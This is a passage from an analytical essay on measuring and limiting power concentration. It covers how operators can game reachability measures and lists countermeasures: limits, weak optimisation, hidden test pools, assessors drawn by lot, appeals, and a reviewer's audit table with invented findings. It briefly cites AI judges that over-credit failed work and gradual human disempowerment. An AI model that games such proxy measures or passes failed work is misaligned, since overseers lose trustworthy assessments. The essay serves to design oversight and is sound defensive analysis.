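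One result that Heitzig and Potham present as an advantage could be a serious loophole. Their measure allows for human error, so a system that maximised it would avoid overwhelming people with options. Suppose the service assumes that families offered four rulebooks pick the one they want 71% of the time. The best menu under their formula then has about six rulebooks. If the service assumes 40% instead, the best menu has one. An operator who wanted to abolish D's rulebook would only have to assume that families often choose wrongly.

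Heitzig and Potham prove the two-button result in a small model, but their predictions about false expectations and the system's own power are informal. They leave empirical tests to a companion paper and call for independent attempts to break the whole approach. They also warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of people.

### Countermeasures

#### Limits in place of maximisation

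An operator who only has to stay below a loss of 0.10 gains nothing by pushing the score from 0.08 to 0.02, and so has less reason to exploit the measure's errors. But Heitzig and Potham note that sometimes no available action may satisfy a limit such as their rule that long-term power must not fall.

Limits also encourage gaming, mostly by operators whose designs fall just above them. For example, a design with a true loss of 0.12 has a 16% chance of passing if the assessment has a typical error of 0.02. If the operator submits five slightly altered versions and the assessment errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 58%. The regulator should therefore count every submission and judge similar ones together.

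#### Weak optimisation

Another approach is to seek a better score rather than the best one, for example by choosing at random among the five best of 20 designs. Heitzig and Potham's system favours higher scores but does not always choose the highest, because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports this approach with what it calls Goldilocks' law: under certain conditions, an agent pursuing even a proxy with little information can improve on the present situation if its capabilities are limited enough.

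Weak optimisation gives a worse result when the only problem is random error. In the contest over reversal cost, a random choice among the best five would have a true reversal cost of about 41, compared with 37 for the apparent winner. Weak optimisation helps only against extremal failure, and nobody can say in advance how weak it has to be. It also does little to stop an operator who falsifies the inputs.

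#### Several measures, some held back

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest further work on combining several proxies for the same goal, since the proxies' errors may partly cancel. Averaging four equally accurate measures halves the typical error if their errors are independent. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because all four measures rely on the operator's records, averaging reduces the typical error by only 8%.

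A measure that the operator doesn't know about is harder to game. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that does well by the usual standards, with fast growth and new technology, while people's share in its decisions shrinks. An operator could report that growth as a success, so a measure of human influence would be a good one to keep from the operator.

An operator can't challenge a test it has never seen, and secret tests also leak. A fair compromise is to publish a large pool of tests and draw a few by lot for each assessment. The operator could still prepare for the pool, but preparing for 200 different disputes under D's rules would come close to keeping D's rulebook usable.

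#### Assessors who don't gain from the result

Independent assessors matter even if everyone is honest. Suppose five honest assessors would score the merger at 0.15 on average, with a typical spread of 0.03. An operator who can hire the most lenient of them will get a score of about 0.115. Assigning assessors by lot removes this advantage, and a levy on all operators could fund their pay.

Outsiders, though, know less than the operator and depend on it for data. They may also get help from AI judges, which are themselves proxies. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures how far such a judge has drifted by its false-pass rate, which is how often it passes work that failed. A regulator could show the judge 50 archives that experts know are unusable. If it accepts 10 of them, its approval of the operator's archive is weak evidence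 that the archive is usable.

#### Appeal by those affected

D's families are the most likely to know that a rulebook isn't followed in practice. An appeal lets them say so, and it can also add an arrangement that every assessor left off the list. An appeal is useful only if the operator takes no irreversible steps, such as deleting files, until it is over.

Appeals favour people who are organised and already discontented. Families whose views have shifted under the merged rules won't complain, and future generations can't. If an appeal needs signatures from 5% of the population, community D can no longer bring one once its share falls to 1%. Giving D's assembly the right to appeal avoids this. A majority that dislikes every reform could also use appeals to obstruct good changes, so each appeal needs a deadline.

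### A reviewer's protocol

A reviewer can check someone else's measurement without repeating all of it. Suppose the operator reports that the merger has an average reachability loss of 0.06, below the regulator's limit of 0.10. The table shows seven checks the reviewer could make, with invented findings where the example has none so far.

| Check | What the operator reports | What the reviewer finds |
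|---|---|---|
| Change the comparison case | The merger adds 7 points to A's share, because a rival would probably have merged the rulebooks | It adds 35 points if no rival acts |
| Divide the list differently | The average loss over 15 arrangements is 0.06 | Ten of the 15 are forms of "A's rules for everyone", and counting them once gives 0.15 |
| Discount near-copies | There are 11.9 effective value systems | There are 1.4 after allowing for similarity |
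| Try to use the option | D's rulebook is available on request | Only 3 of 20 test disputes get a ruling under D's rules |
| Look past the horizon | Undoing the merger would cost 50 after ten years | The licence for D's software ends in year eleven, and nobody has priced a replacement |
| Repeat the estimate independently | The operator's staff made every estimate | An assessor drawn by lot puts the loss at 0.17 |
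| Ask those who stand to lose | Nobody objected | D's assembly had not heard of the merger |

The order can vary, but the reviewer should try the option early, because it takes little effort and is hard to argue with. A mistake in dividing the list takes an afternoon to correct. If D's rules can't produce a ruling in 17 of 20 disputes, the 0.2 chance the assessors gave to free choice among the rulebooks may be too high, and they have to estimate it again.

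Based on these findings, the reviewer would reject the 0.06 figure and report a loss of at least 0.15, which is over the limit. The operator would have to keep the old case files until D's assembly decided whether to appeal.
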